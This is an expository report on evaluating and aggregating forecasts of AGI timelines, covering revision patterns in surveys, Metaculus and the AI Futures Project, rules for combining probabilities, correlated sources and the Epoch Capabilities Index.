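Suppose a forecaster gives AGI by 2035 a 50% chance, and an important test result is due next month. She thinks the result has a 60% chance of being good, which would raise her forecast to 60%, and a 40% chance of being bad, which would lower it to 35%. On average, her forecast next month will be 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 35% = 50%, the same as today. If the average were 55%, she would have reason to say 55% now.

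A well-informed forecaster's expected revision is zero. If someone's probability keeps rising, they may be responding too slowly to news, so that each revision partly makes up for the last one being too small. If it repeatedly jumps up and then falls back, they are probably overreacting.

A single long run of revisions in the same direction doesn't prove that a forecaster updates too slowly. If rises and falls are equally likely, five revisions in a row will go the same way about 6% of the time, so among twenty good forecasters, one would probably have such a run. Rises and falls can also differ in size and likelihood. Someone who thinks AI progress will probably continue but might stall could have an 80% chance of raising their forecast by one point each month and a 20% chance of lowering it by four. The expected change is still zero, but five revisions in a row will all be rises about a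 third of the time.

The rule applies to the probability of an event by a fixed date, not to the median date, which is what most sources publish. For example, a forecaster who gives AGI a constant 3.4% chance of arriving in each year has a median 20 years away. After a year without AGI, her median is still 20 years away, so the date has moved a year later. Her probability of AGI by the original date has fallen from 50% to 48.2%, which balances the 3.4% chance that it would have risen to 100%. A forecaster can therefore say "twenty years away" every year without making a mistake. Time passing without AGI can only push the median later, so a move to an earlier date needs some other explanation.

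### The researcher surveys

In each new edition of the AI Impacts survey, respondents have collectively put a 50% chance of HLMI at an earlier date. The figures come from Portfolio.

| Survey | 50% date for HLMI | Years away | Change in the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 | – |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 | 2 years earlier |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 | 12 years earlier |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 18 | 5 years earlier |

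Three moves in the same direction would occur by chance a quarter of the time. Most of the change also came in a single step, between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, which were fourteen months apart. OpenAI released ChatGPT between them, and a good forecaster would make one big revision after one big surprise. The further five-year shift in the next edition looks more like slow updating, but a single revision is weak evidence.

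The respondents also changed. The 2022 edition had about 700 participants from two AI venues, while the 2023 edition had 2,778 from six, according to AI Impacts. The latest analysis uses 1,580 responses, again from six venues. The median could therefore have moved without anyone changing their mind. Comparing only researchers from the two original venues would show how much of the 2023 jump came from the wider sample.

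Portfolio also reports that the latest sample probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, because their employers publish less than they used to. If those researchers expect HLMI sooner than others do, the sample understates how far predictions have moved towards earlier dates.

Adamczewski found that using medians instead of averages would change the combined curve considerably, so a comparison between editions is only safe if the analysts combined the answers in the same way. Even careful summaries differ slightly, with Sarma and colleagues describing the change between 2022 and 2023 as 13 years rather than 12. They also report that the date for full automation of labor moved from 2164 to 2116, and it has since moved to 2098. This second series also shows dates moving earlier, but it comes from the same surveys and has the same weaknesses.

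The head of department can reasonably expect the next edition to give an even earlier date. This doesn't conflict with the zero-revision rule, which is about what the forecasters knew when they answered in December 2024. She has seen nearly two more years of results, including time horizons that grew faster than most panels expected.

### Metaculus's two questions

Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that on 31 October 2022 the Metaculus median was 2028 for the weakly general system and 2040 for the harder question. Four years later the medians were September 2027 and November 2030. The median for the harder question fell by about ten years, while the median for the weakly general system ended close to where it started.

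Neither median moved steadily in one direction. The harder question's median had already reached April 2030 in the copy dated February 2025, but by October 2026 it had moved seven months later. The weakly general median moved later between August 2025 and mid-2026, but by late October 2026 it was almost ten months earlier than in the June copy. A crowd that only underreacted to good news about AI would not produce this pattern.

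The dates could have moved later without forecasters thinking that progress had slowed. In October 2026 they gave the weakly general system a 50% chance of arriving by 3 September 2027 and a 75% chance by 1 November 2029. If the first date passes, everyone agrees that no system has qualified, and nothing else has changed, half of the original probability will remain. The old 75% date splits that remainder in half, so it will become the new median. The median would then move 26 months later only because time had passed.

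That question may also be delayed partly because developers with better systems don't bother to run the specified tests.

The group of forecasters also changes. The harder question has gained about 400 forecasters since the February 2025 copy, and the newest forecasts get most of the weight. If the newcomers hold different views from the people they displace, the published median will move even if nobody revises a forecast. Following the same people over time would avoid this, but the published median isn't calculated that way.

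### The AI Futures Project

The AI Futures Project's forecasts are easier to test because the same few people make them and explain each change. In 2018, Kokotajlo's median date for AGI was 2070. His dates have since become much earlier, though they have moved both earlier and later since mid-2024.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* reports that Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an intelligence explosion moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing the scenario. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) then dated full automation of coding about three to five years later than the previous model had. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) moved the date earlier, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) moved it slightly earlier still. The latest revision is *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues,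 10 November 2026).

| Published | Milestone | Change |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion, Kokotajlo's median | From 2027 to 2028 |
| December 2025 | Full automation of coding, the team's model | 3 to 5 years later |
| April 2026 | Automated coder, Kokotajlo's median | From late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | The team's timelines in general | Slightly earlier |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher, all authors | Now likely in 2027; Kokotajlo had given 50% before 2029 |

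Two revisions went later and three earlier, so there is no sign of a consistent bias. The size of the revisions is more worrying. The December model put coding automation years later, partly because the team had come to expect less AI speedup of research before coding was fully automated. Eleven months later, the forecast moved to 2027, mainly because METR estimated that AI was already speeding up Anthropic's progress considerably. One reversal isn't enough to show whether the team overcorrected in December or the evidence changed.

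Part of each change came from different assumptions and measurements rather than news about AI. One reason for the April revision was that Kokotajlo, impressed by Opus 4.6, lowered from three years to one year the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need. That removes about 1.6 doublings, which at his estimate of four months per doubling accounts for about six months of a total change of roughly a year and a half. The team also switched to METR's new task suite, on which the measured trend was faster. By November the forecasts assumed no substantial deliberate slowdown, which makes their dates earlier than if they had allowed for regulation or a pause.

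The milestones differ too. The one in the last row, a superhuman researcher, is reached when a company would rather lose all its human researchers than keep the world's best ones and have no AI. An automated coder only has to replace programmers, so the change from mid-2028 to 2027 understates how much the team's forecast shifted.

Readers can also mistake the difference between a mode and a median for a change in forecast. AI 2027 set its scenario in 2027 because that was Kokotajlo's mode, the year he considered most likely, but his median was already 2028. Comparing the scenario's year with a later median therefore overstates the shift by a year. According to Longterm Wiki, the team published a correction of press reports about its changing dates in January 2026 and stressed that it had never been confident AGI would arrive in 2027.

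In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the AI commentator Zvi in effect applies the zero-revision rule to everyone who moved their dates after METR's report. He asks what they had expected a report from inside Anthropic to contain, given what the company had already announced. If they could have guessed its contents, they should have revised months earlier. The criticism is fair to anyone who was waiting for confirmation they thought likely, but less fair to someone with serious doubts about the companies' own claims, for whom independent confirmation was new information. Zvi himself puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

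Sarma and colleagues find the general shift towards earlier AGI dates more convincing because it appears in surveys, markets and compute models. But all of these forecasters saw the same AI systems come out, so they agree partly because they had the same information.

The head of department can apply the revision test by writing down, before a source's next update, which way she expects its forecast to move. If she can confidently predict the direction using only what the forecasters already know, and she is repeatedly right, they are updating too slowly. A pattern she notices only after looking back through twenty sources is much weaker evidence.

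### Whether accurate forecasters agree about the long run

The people with the best scores on short-term questions do not appear to share a view of the distant future that could help in judging long-range predictions. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compared participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions from the 2022 tournament with their estimates of various existential risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

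This means that neither optimists nor pessimists can say the better forecasters agree with them. One side may still be right, for reasons that had no bearing on the 38 questions. Luck could also be hiding a connection between skill and long-run views. If nine-tenths of the variation in people's scores was luck, a true correlation of 0.4 would show up as about 0.13, which is too small to distinguish from zero with 169 participants. Finally, the long-run questions were about risk, and someone can expect AGI soon without expecting it to be dangerous.

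The tournament asked when "advanced AI" would arrive, defining it by four tests similar to those in the harder Metaculus question but leaving out the model car. The superforecasters' median was 2060 and the AI experts' was 2046. The experts had done better on the tournament's AI questions, which is some reason to prefer their date. But only nine AI experts answered, and their advantage came from essentially one or two surprises about language models. Progress in test scores may also be a poor guide to when the remaining obstacles to AGI will be overcome.

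Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that survey respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 forecast 2025 about as well as those who expected it later. Those who expected it later scored slightly better, but the difference could be due to chance. People can agree about next year's benchmarks and still disagree about what large benchmark gains will lead to. Epoch AI mentions Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027* and whose median for AGI was then about 2031, and Ege Erdil, who has argued for timelines of several decades.

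A good short-run record is therefore a reason to trust someone's forecast of next year's benchmark scores or time horizons, but only a weak reason to prefer their date for AGI.

### Contradictions that show up early

Some long-range forecasts fail before their date arrives because they contradict each other. After the 2022 tournament, its organisers asked participants how likely world output was to exceed its previous record by more than 15% in some year. They asked about 2070 in one question and 2100 in another. Hadshar gives the medians.

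| Group | Chance by 2070 | Chance by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 3.8% | 3% |
| All experts | 16% | 10% |
| AI experts | 15% | 5% |

Anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100, so the figure for 2100 can't be lower than the figure for 2070. If every participant had been consistent, the medians would have been too. The 2070 question called the event "transformative AI", which may have led participants to picture something other than economic growth alone.

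The superforecasters' AGI figures are also hard to reconcile. They gave a 50% chance of advanced AI by 2060 in the tournament, but only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070 in the survey afterwards. The survey defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labor or that transforms the world as profoundly. That target is harder, so both figures could be right, but only if there were a very long gap between AI passing the tournament's four tests and AI replacing workers. About 26% of superforecasters gave AGI by 2070 at least a 50% chance, while about 38% agreed that it would arise within 50 years.

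These contradictions show that a person's answer depends heavily on the question, though they don't show which answer is wrong. The head of department should therefore treat 2060 as tentative. Where a source has answered several related questions, she can check the answers against each other in a few minutes.

### Milestones that come due sooner

Sarma and colleagues conclude that the field lacks the resolved forecasts needed to check anyone's calibration on AGI. They recommend tournaments on intermediate milestones, where forecasters could be scored now. The milestones have to be ones that people who predict different dates for AGI disagree about.

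Experts and superforecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel gave nearly the same answer to the question about the 80% time horizon at the end of 2026, so almost any result will be about equally close to both forecasts. The question about eight-hour tasks is more useful for comparing groups, because the public's date is seven years later than the experts' and nine years later than the superforecasters'. If an AI system manages such tasks in 2027, all three groups will have predicted too late a date, the public by far the latest.

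A question about a milestone may also have only one informative outcome. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, and AI experts gave 9%. If he does, the result will favor the experts by nine to one, but if he doesn't, it will favor the superforecasters by only 99 to 91. Both groups expect that he won't, so the question will probably provide very little evidence about which group forecasts better.

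Sarma and colleagues suggest watching for AI systems that complete several-week software projects without help, and treating their arrival as a reason to revise any plan that assumes AGI is far off. Suppose someone who expects AGI around 2032 gives such systems an 80% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, before the course begins, and someone who expects AGI around 2050 gives them a 30% chance. If the head of department trusts both forecasters equally beforehand, the arrival of such systems by that date should raise her trust in the first from 50% to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.3) = 73%, and their absence should lower it to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.7) = 22%.

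Someone comparing two forecasts of when AGI will arrive needs each forecaster's probability that AI will complete long software projects by some earlier date, written down before the result is known. Otherwise a forecaster who expected AGI in 2050 can say afterwards that such projects were always going to come early and that the hard part is still ahead. That may be true, since a system could manage these projects and still lack an insight that AGI requires. The person comparing the forecasts should therefore also ask each forecaster which result would change their date, and by how many years.

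## Combining the predictions without counting evidence twice

The head of department now has several differing probabilities that bear on her question. Combining them is usually better than picking the source she trusts most, but it only removes errors that the forecasters don't share.

### What averaging gains

Suppose three forecasters predict that the best score on a benchmark will be 50, 60 and 85. The average prediction is 65, and the actual best score is 70.

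| Forecast | Squared error | Squared distance from the average |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 400 | 225 |
| 60 | 100 | 25 |
| 85 | 225 | 400 |
| Average of the three rows | 241.7 | 216.7 |

The average forecast missed by 5, so its squared error is 25, which is exactly 241.7 − 216.7. To see why, call the forecasts xᵢ, their average m and the result t. Each error has two parts:

xᵢ − t = (xᵢ − m) + (m − t)

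Squaring this gives (xᵢ − m)² + 2(xᵢ − m)(m − t) + (m − t)². Averaging over the forecasters removes the middle term, because the distances above and below m cancel. Rearranging what remains gives:

squared error of the average = average squared error − spread

The spread is the forecasts' average squared distance from m, the average forecast. The spread can't be negative, so the squared error of m is never larger than the forecasters' average squared error, and it is smaller whenever they disagree.

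The average can still be far off. If the result had been 95, the average squared error of the three forecasts would have been 1,116.7. Subtracting the same spread leaves 900, which is the squared error of the average, so the average would have missed by 30, while the forecaster who said 85 would have missed by only 10. Averaging would have cancelled little of the error because all three forecasts would have been too low, as most forecasts of benchmark scores have been.

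The identity also holds for probabilities if the outcome is counted as 0 or 1, so the Brier score of an average forecast equals the average of the individual Brier scores minus the spread. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a forecasting program from the investment firm Bridgewater that answers each question ten times. On a set of ForecastBench questions, a single answer scored 0.1182 and the mean of ten scored 0.1140 (lower is better). The difference implies that the ten answers were typically about six percentage points from their mean.

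They also had a language model read the ten answers and pick the best one, which scored 0.1191, worse than the plain mean. A version that identified what the answers disagreed about, searched for the facts and revised the forecast only when it was confident scored 0.1125. Similarly, if two of the head of department's sources differ because one uses an old METR reading, she should correct that reading before she averages anything.

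Adding a weaker forecast can help too. On 1,610 questions from a busy prediction market, the market price scored 0.111 and Bridgewater's program scored 0.126, but a mixture with about two-thirds of the weight on the price scored 0.106. For two forecasts with weights w and 1 − w, the spread is w(1 − w) times their squared difference. These scores therefore imply that the program and the market typically differed by about 20 percentage points. On an easier set of market questions, where the program was more accurate than the price, mixing in the price made the program's forecasts slightly worse.

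### Four ways to combine probabilities

The simplest rules are the median and the linear average, which is the ordinary mean of the probabilities. The geometric mean of odds converts each probability p to odds, p/(1 − p), takes the nth root of the product of the n odds, and converts the result back to a probability. This is the same as averaging the logarithms of the odds. The last rule, extremizing, multiplies that average logarithm by a factor above 1, which pushes the result away from 50%. The table uses a factor of √3, about 1.73.

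| Rule | 10%, 20%, 60% | 0.1%, 20%, 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 20% | 20% |
| Linear average | 30% | 27% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 26% | 7% |
| The same, pushed away from 50% | 14% | 1% |

Lowering one forecast from 10% to 0.1% doesn't change the median and barely changes the linear average, but it cuts the geometric mean of odds from 26% to 7%. Whether that is good depends on what the person who said 0.1% knows.

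The linear average suits a case where exactly one source is right and nobody can tell which. Each source's weight is then the probability that it is the right one, and the result follows from the ordinary rules of probability. *Average probabilities, not log odds* defends the linear average as the default and shows what can go wrong with the alternative, the geometric mean of odds. Three experts consider three events, exactly one of which must happen. Each expert gives 50% to a different event and 25% to each of the other two. The geometric mean of odds gives every event a probability of 32.5%, so the three add up to only 97.4%. Scaling them up to 100% fixes the total, but the first event's probability then rises to 33.3% merely because someone asked about the other two.

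Another objection in the post is that a single unreliable source can move an average of logarithms arbitrarily far, whereas one probability among many can move the linear average only a little. A reader replied with the example of a lottery. Nine people put the chance of winning at 1 in 100 million, and a tenth puts it at 1 in 10. The linear average is about 1 in 100, which would make the ticket a bargain, while the geometric mean of odds is about 1 in 20 million. Another reader pointed out that the tenth person might have looked up something the other nine only guessed at. The numbers are the same whether the tenth person is mistaken or better informed, so no rule that uses only the numbers can be right in both cases.

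The geometric mean of odds has two mathematical advantages. Its logarithmic score is guaranteed to beat the forecasters' average score, by the same amount whatever happens. The linear average has the same guarantee for the Brier score. The geometric mean of odds also gives the same result whether forecasts are combined before or after an update on new evidence. Suppose two forecasters give 50% and 20%, and then both see a test result that multiplies the odds by four. Their probabilities become 80% and 50%, and the geometric mean of odds is 67% in either order. The linear average gives 68% if the forecasts are combined before the update and 65% if they are combined after.

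Extremizing is instead based on the idea that each forecaster may have seen only part of the evidence. In another example from *Average probabilities, not log odds*, two experts begin at 50%, and each finds separate evidence that favours "no" by three to one, so both end at 25%. Together, their evidence favours "no" by nine to one, so the right answer is 10%, but any average of their forecasts is 25%.

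If both experts had begun at 10%, moving up to 25% would mean that each had found evidence favouring "yes" by three to one. The right answer would then be 50%, and pushing 25% further from 50% would be a mistake. The push should be away from where the forecasters started. With L for the average logarithm of the odds, b for the logarithm of the starting odds and d for the factor, the formula is:

combined log odds = b + d × (L − b)

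Both examples need d = 2. If the two experts had read the same evidence, the right factor would have been 1.

All four rules are for probabilities of the same event by the same date. Averaging predicted dates is riskier. Sarma and colleagues describe two camps. One thinks larger versions of current systems will be enough for AGI and expects it in the late 2020s or early 2030s. The other thinks researchers need new methods and expects it in the 2050s or later. Averaging 2030 and 2055 gives about 2042, which neither camp considers likely. Combining the two camps' probabilities for each year preserves their disagreement.

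### How the rules have performed

On 899 resolved yes/no questions from Metaculus, the rules had the following Brier scores.

| Rule | Every forecaster counts equally | Newer forecasts count more |
|---|---|---|
| Linear average | 0.138 | 0.122 |
| Median | 0.134 | 0.121 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.130 | 0.116 |
| The same, pushed away from 50% | 0.126 | 0.111 |
| The same, pushed away from 36% | 0.120 | 0.106 |

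The 36% in the last row is the share of these questions that resolved "yes". Nobody knew that figure when the questions were open, so the last row looks somewhat better than it should.

Giving newer forecasts more weight improved the unpushed rules by 0.013 to 0.016, about twice the difference between the best and worst of those rules. The head of department is therefore likely to gain more from finding out which of her figures are out of date than from spending the same time choosing a formula.

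The choice of aggregation rule matters even less when forecasts are close together. For the ten answers from Bridgewater's program, the mean scored 0.1140 and the median 0.1138. If all the forecasts lie between 10% and 90%, the linear average and the geometric mean of odds typically differ by at most three percentage points.

The evidence on extremizing is mixed. In *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, Satopää and colleagues (2014) studied about 1,300 forecasters and 69 geopolitical questions and found that the best factor was between 1.16 and 3.92. Alur and colleagues used √3 (about 1.73), a value that the computer scientists Eric Neyman and Tim Roughgarden had derived mathematically. This improved the program's score from 0.1140 to 0.1085. Superforecasters' answers to the same questions scored best with almost the same factor, 1.72.

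On an overlapping set of 847 Metaculus questions, however, extremizing by a factor of 2.5 left the Brier score roughly unchanged and worsened the logarithmic score from 0.370 to 0.386, because it made confident mistakes more confident. Extremizing helps when a crowd is too cautious, but Metaculus's crowd has at times been overconfident about dates and quantities in AI. The head of department would therefore need evidence that the crowd is too cautious before extremizing its forecasts.

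She can therefore use the geometric mean of odds for people's overall judgments and the linear average for models with rival assumptions. The median is the safer choice if she suspects that a source is badly wrong but has no good reason to exclude it.

### Epoch AI's ten forecasts

Epoch AI applied this division of labor in its 2023 literature review, which covers five model-based and five judgment-based forecasts of AGI or transformative AI. Three of the models have not come up earlier in this report. The insights-based model estimates what share of the necessary discoveries researchers have already made and assumes the rest will come at a steady rate. The whole brain emulation model estimates when someone could scan a human brain and run it on a computer. The phase transitions model is based on how often the world economy has shifted to much faster growth.

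Eight staff members each divided 100% of their trust among the five models, and did the same for the five judgments. The last column shows their average weights.

| Forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors (Cotra's model) | 8% | 47% | 78% | 0.50 |
| Davidson's model of past failures | 6% | 11% | 20% | 0.28 |
| Insights-based model | 4% | 8% | 15% | 0.03 |
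| Whole brain emulation | 1% | 25% | 88% | 0.03 |
| Phase transitions | 3% | 8% | 21% | 0.16 |
| **Models combined** | **8%** | **27%** | **54%** | |
| AI Impacts survey, 2022 | 12% | 40% | 74% | 0.08 |
| Metaculus | 29% | 63% | 83% | 0.23 |
| Samotsvety | 28% | 60% | 89% | 0.40 |
| Cotra's own view | 15% | 60% | 97% | 0.17 |
| Karnofsky | 24% | 44% | 67% | 0.12 |
| **Judgments combined** | **25%** | **57%** | **88%** | |

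Epoch AI fitted a gamma curve to each forecast. It then combined the models with a linear average, treating each model's weight as the probability that its assumptions are correct. It combined the judgments with the geometric mean of odds, because each judgment is somebody's overall view. Readers can check the judgments' figure for 2050 from the table.

| Forecast | By 2050 | Odds | Log of odds | Weight | Log × weight |
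|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey | 40% | 0.67 | −0.405 | 0.08 | −0.032 |
| Metaculus | 63% | 1.70 | 0.532 | 0.23 | 0.122 |
| Samotsvety | 60% | 1.50 | 0.405 | 0.40 | 0.162 |
| Cotra | 60% | 1.50 | 0.405 | 0.17 | 0.069 |
| Karnofsky | 44% | 0.79 | −0.241 | 0.12 | −0.029 |

The last column adds up to 0.292. The combined odds are e^0.292 = 1.34, and the probability is 1.34/2.34 = 57%.

The next table recalculates both 2050 figures with other rules and weights.

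| Method | Models, by 2050 | Judgments, by 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear average, staff weights | 29% | 57% |
| Geometric mean of odds, staff weights | 24% | 57% |
| The same, pushed away from 50% by √3 | 12% | 62% |
| Linear average, equal weights | 20% | 53% |
| Geometric mean of odds, equal weights | 16% | 53% |
| Median, equal weights | 11% | 60% |
| Each staff member's own weights, with the review's rule for that group | 16% to 41% | 54% to 59% |

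(The first row gives 29% for the models where the published figure is 27%, because the published figure combines the fitted curves.)

The judgments fall between 53% and 62% under every method. The models range from 11% to 41%, so the 27% figure mostly reflects how much the staff trusted Cotra's model. One staff member gave that model 83% of the weight and another gave it 14%. Epoch AI warns that the combined dates depend on the weights and even more on the rule for combining the forecasts. But for the models' 2050 figure, the weights matter more than the choice between the two kinds of average.

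The linear average also assumes that only one of the five models can be right, but brain emulation and ordinary machine learning are two routes to the same result, and both could work. If the 47% and the 25% were both correct and the routes were independent, the chance that at least one had succeeded by 2050 would be 1 − 0.53 × 0.75 = 60%. This is higher than either figure, while an average always lies between them. The error has little effect here only because brain emulation has 3% of the weight.

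The combined median was 2089 for the models and 2045 for the judgments. Epoch AI kept the two groups separate rather than averaging them to get 2067. It sees the models as material for forming an initial view, and the judgments as what people conclude after weighing everything, including the models. Cotra derived her own forecast from an updated version of biological anchors, and Karnofsky's draws on several of the models. Averaging the two groups would therefore count biological anchors once as a model and again through the judgments it informed.

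The staff's weights were also correlated. Those who gave more weight to biological anchors tended to give more weight to Cotra's own forecast, with a correlation of about 0.6 across the eight people.

### When ten forecasts count as fewer than two

Suppose the errors of n forecasts all have the same variance s², and any two of them have correlation r. The error of their average then has variance:

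s² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

If the errors were independent, the average of k forecasts would have variance s²/k. Setting the two expressions equal gives the number of independent forecasts that would be as good as the n correlated ones:

k = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Ten forecasts with a correlation of 0.6 give 10/(1 + 9 × 0.6) = 10/6.4, or about 1.6.

| Number of forecasts | r = 0 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
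| 3 | 3 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

k never exceeds 1/r, however many forecasts there are. Three forecasters with a correlation of 0.3 are worth more than a thousand with a correlation of 0.6. The 1,900 forecasters on Metaculus's harder AGI question should therefore go into the head of department's list as one entry, because if she weighted sources by headcount, the others would have almost no effect on the result.

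The formula can also guide extremizing. In a simple model where each forecaster starts from the same odds and sees one noisy signal of equal quality, the correct factor d is exactly k. For two forecasters with independent evidence, the factor is 2, as in the two-expert example. For ten forecasters whose signals have a correlation of 0.6, it is only 1.6. A factor of √3 would be correct for a large crowd whose signals have a correlation of about 0.58.

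Measuring r requires past numerical forecasts and their outcomes. For a large group, r is roughly the mean squared error of the group's average forecast divided by the mean squared error of its members' individual forecasts, taken over many questions. Errors from unforeseeable events count as shared, which is correct here because averaging can't remove them either. AI forecasting has few resolved questions, and they cluster around the same advances in language models, so any value of r for AI is a guess. Repeating the calculation with r at 0.3 and 0.6 shows how much the result depends on that guess.

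### What forecasters do when they see each other's answers

Some of the correlation between predictions comes from shared data. The AI Futures Project's model uses METR's time horizons, Sarma and colleagues extend the trend in them, and one of the LEAP panel's questions is based on them. Many compute forecasts start from Epoch AI's estimates. The rest of the correlation arises because forecasters read each other's work.

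Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) tested how seeing other people's answers affects a group's estimates in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*. They asked 144 students factual questions, such as the length of the border between Switzerland and Italy, and let them revise their answers over several rounds. Some students saw others' answers and some didn't. Among those who did, the answers moved closer together and the students became more confident, but the group's average got no more accurate.

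The error identity implies that if the spread shrinks and the average's error stays the same, the typical individual's error must fall. Each student therefore had good reason to look at the others' answers. But people who read the group's answers afterwards lost out if they took the narrow range as a sign that the group knew the answer.

In *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds*, Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) found that exchanging answers made group estimates more accurate when everyone in the network had equal influence. When one central person had most of the influence, the group moved towards that person's estimate, whether it was good or bad. AI forecasting looks more like the centralised network, since a few organisations produce most of the measurements and models that everyone else discusses.

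Sarma and colleagues note that superforecasters and experts in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament still disagreed substantially about the risks from AI after months of structured debate. Forecasts from the two groups are probably less correlated with each other than forecasts within either group, so having both is more useful.

### Whether agreement across methods is strong evidence

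Sarma and colleagues give extra weight to the shift towards earlier AGI dates across surveys, markets and compute models, and they call these methods independent. A calculation shows how much the extra weight depends on the methods being independent.

Suppose the head of department is undecided about whether AGI is closer than people thought five years ago. If it is, she expects any one method to show earlier dates with 80% probability. If it isn't, publicity about AI might still produce earlier dates with 40% probability. Each shift to earlier dates then favours "closer" by two to one.

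| How the three methods are related | Combined evidence | Her probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 8 to 1 | 89% |
| Correlation of 0.6 (k = 1.4) | about 2.6 to 1 | 72% |
| Three versions of one method | 2 to 1 | 67% |

(The middle row raises 2 to the power of k, which is only a rough rule.)

Much of the evidence in the same RAND report points to the lower rows. Sarma and colleagues describe compute-based forecasting as a young field with few independent models. They count AI companies' investments as a further signal, but acknowledge that the companies investing most also make the boldest forecasts, so the two reinforce each other. To illustrate the agreement, they cite an "independent European policy assessment" that put AGI plausibly between 2030 and 2040 or earlier. RAND also published that assessment, and Sarma and colleagues describe it as a review of the same evidence.

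The models' dates also moved earlier partly because of changes in judgment. Epoch AI reports that Cotra's shift came partly from a lower bar for what counts as transformative AI and partly from greater confidence that scaling up deep learning would be enough. Survey respondents at the time could have made the same judgments. Samotsvety's forecasts became earlier largely because its members shifted from outside-view models towards inside-view ones such as Cotra's.

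Agreement among the survey, the market and the compute model still makes it unlikely that a quirk of one method produced the whole shift. A survey can be wrong because of its wording and a market because few people trade in it, but neither flaw would affect a compute model. The agreement does little to rule out an error common to all three, such as giving too much weight to how well systems do on tests.

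### Tracing shared inputs and grouping the sources

The head of department can find the overlaps in her own list by checking what data each forecast uses, which models or reports it cites, and whether the same people worked on several of the forecasts. She can also suppose that one input is wrong and count the entries that would have to change. If METR's longest tasks turned out to be much easier for AI than real work of the same length, the trend line and the AI Futures Project's dates would both need revising, and so would most forecasts by people who rely on METR's chart.

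| Source | Main inputs | Group |
|---|---|---|
| METR's trend, extended to week-long tasks | METR's tests | METR's measurements |
| AI Futures Project's date for an automated coder | METR's tests, programmers' speed-up, company revenue | METR's measurements, in part |
| LEAP panel on eight-hour tasks | Judgments about the measure that METR reports | METR's measurements, in part |
| OpenAI's record of research tasks | The company's own logs | Company data |
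| Anthropic's announcement | What the company knows and hopes | Company data |
| Metaculus on general AI | Judgments based on all of the above | Crowds |
| Prediction-market contract | Judgments based on all of the above | Crowds |
| AI Impacts survey | Researchers' judgments in December 2024 | Researchers |

The groups aren't independent either, since crowd forecasters read the other sources. But sorting the eight entries into four groups keeps the METR group from outweighing the others just because so many people have reused its chart. She should still combine forecasts only after converting them to the same event and date.

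The next step is to combine the forecasts within each group and then combine the groups. Suppose four METR-based forecasts each give an event 70% and one unrelated forecast gives it 40%. A linear average of all five is 64%. If the four have a correlation of 0.8, they count as about 4/(1 + 3 × 0.8) = 1.2 independent forecasts. Weighting the group by 1.2 and the unrelated forecast by 1 gives 56%. Giving the group and the unrelated forecast equal weight gives 55%, so the formula makes little difference here once the forecasts are grouped correctly.

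The judgment-based forecasts in the 2023 review can be regrouped in the same way. Cotra's and Karnofsky's forecasts form one group because both rely on biological anchors. Samotsvety's and Metaculus's can form a second, since Epoch AI notes that Samotsvety's members were selected partly for doing well on Metaculus. The AI Impacts survey is the third. If each group gets equal weight, split equally among its forecasts, the geometric mean of odds for 2050 is 51%, compared with 57% in the review. The result is lower because the survey's weight rises from 8% to a third.

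That may be too much weight for a survey that Epoch AI's staff trusted least, and whose respondents had no forecasting record. Grouping shows which sources duplicate each other, but not which are accurate. A good record on similar questions is a reason to give a group more than an equal share. Because few AI questions have resolved, that group's weight should be only modestly larger, perhaps one and a half times another group's rather than five times. The head of department should choose these weights before she calculates the result, for the same reason that she listed her sources before looking at their answers.

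## Making, recording and updating a complete estimate

The head of department can practise the whole procedure by estimating what the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) will be at the end of 2027, since the answer will be known before her course begins. The answer is also relevant to the course, because when Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon.

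### How the index works

The index gives each AI model a single score based on its results on many benchmarks. Epoch AI relates that score to benchmark results with S-shaped curves, which have this general form:

expected result = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

*C* is the model's ability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* is how steeply results rise with ability. A program estimates all these numbers together from every available result. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get a score. The scale is arbitrary and has no maximum. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

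On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 160 and a slope of 0.2, a model at 150 should score 12%, a model at 160 should score 50%, and a model at 170 should score 88%. A model at 180 should score 98% and one at 190 should score 99.8%, so their scores barely differ. The index needs harder benchmarks to keep measuring progress.

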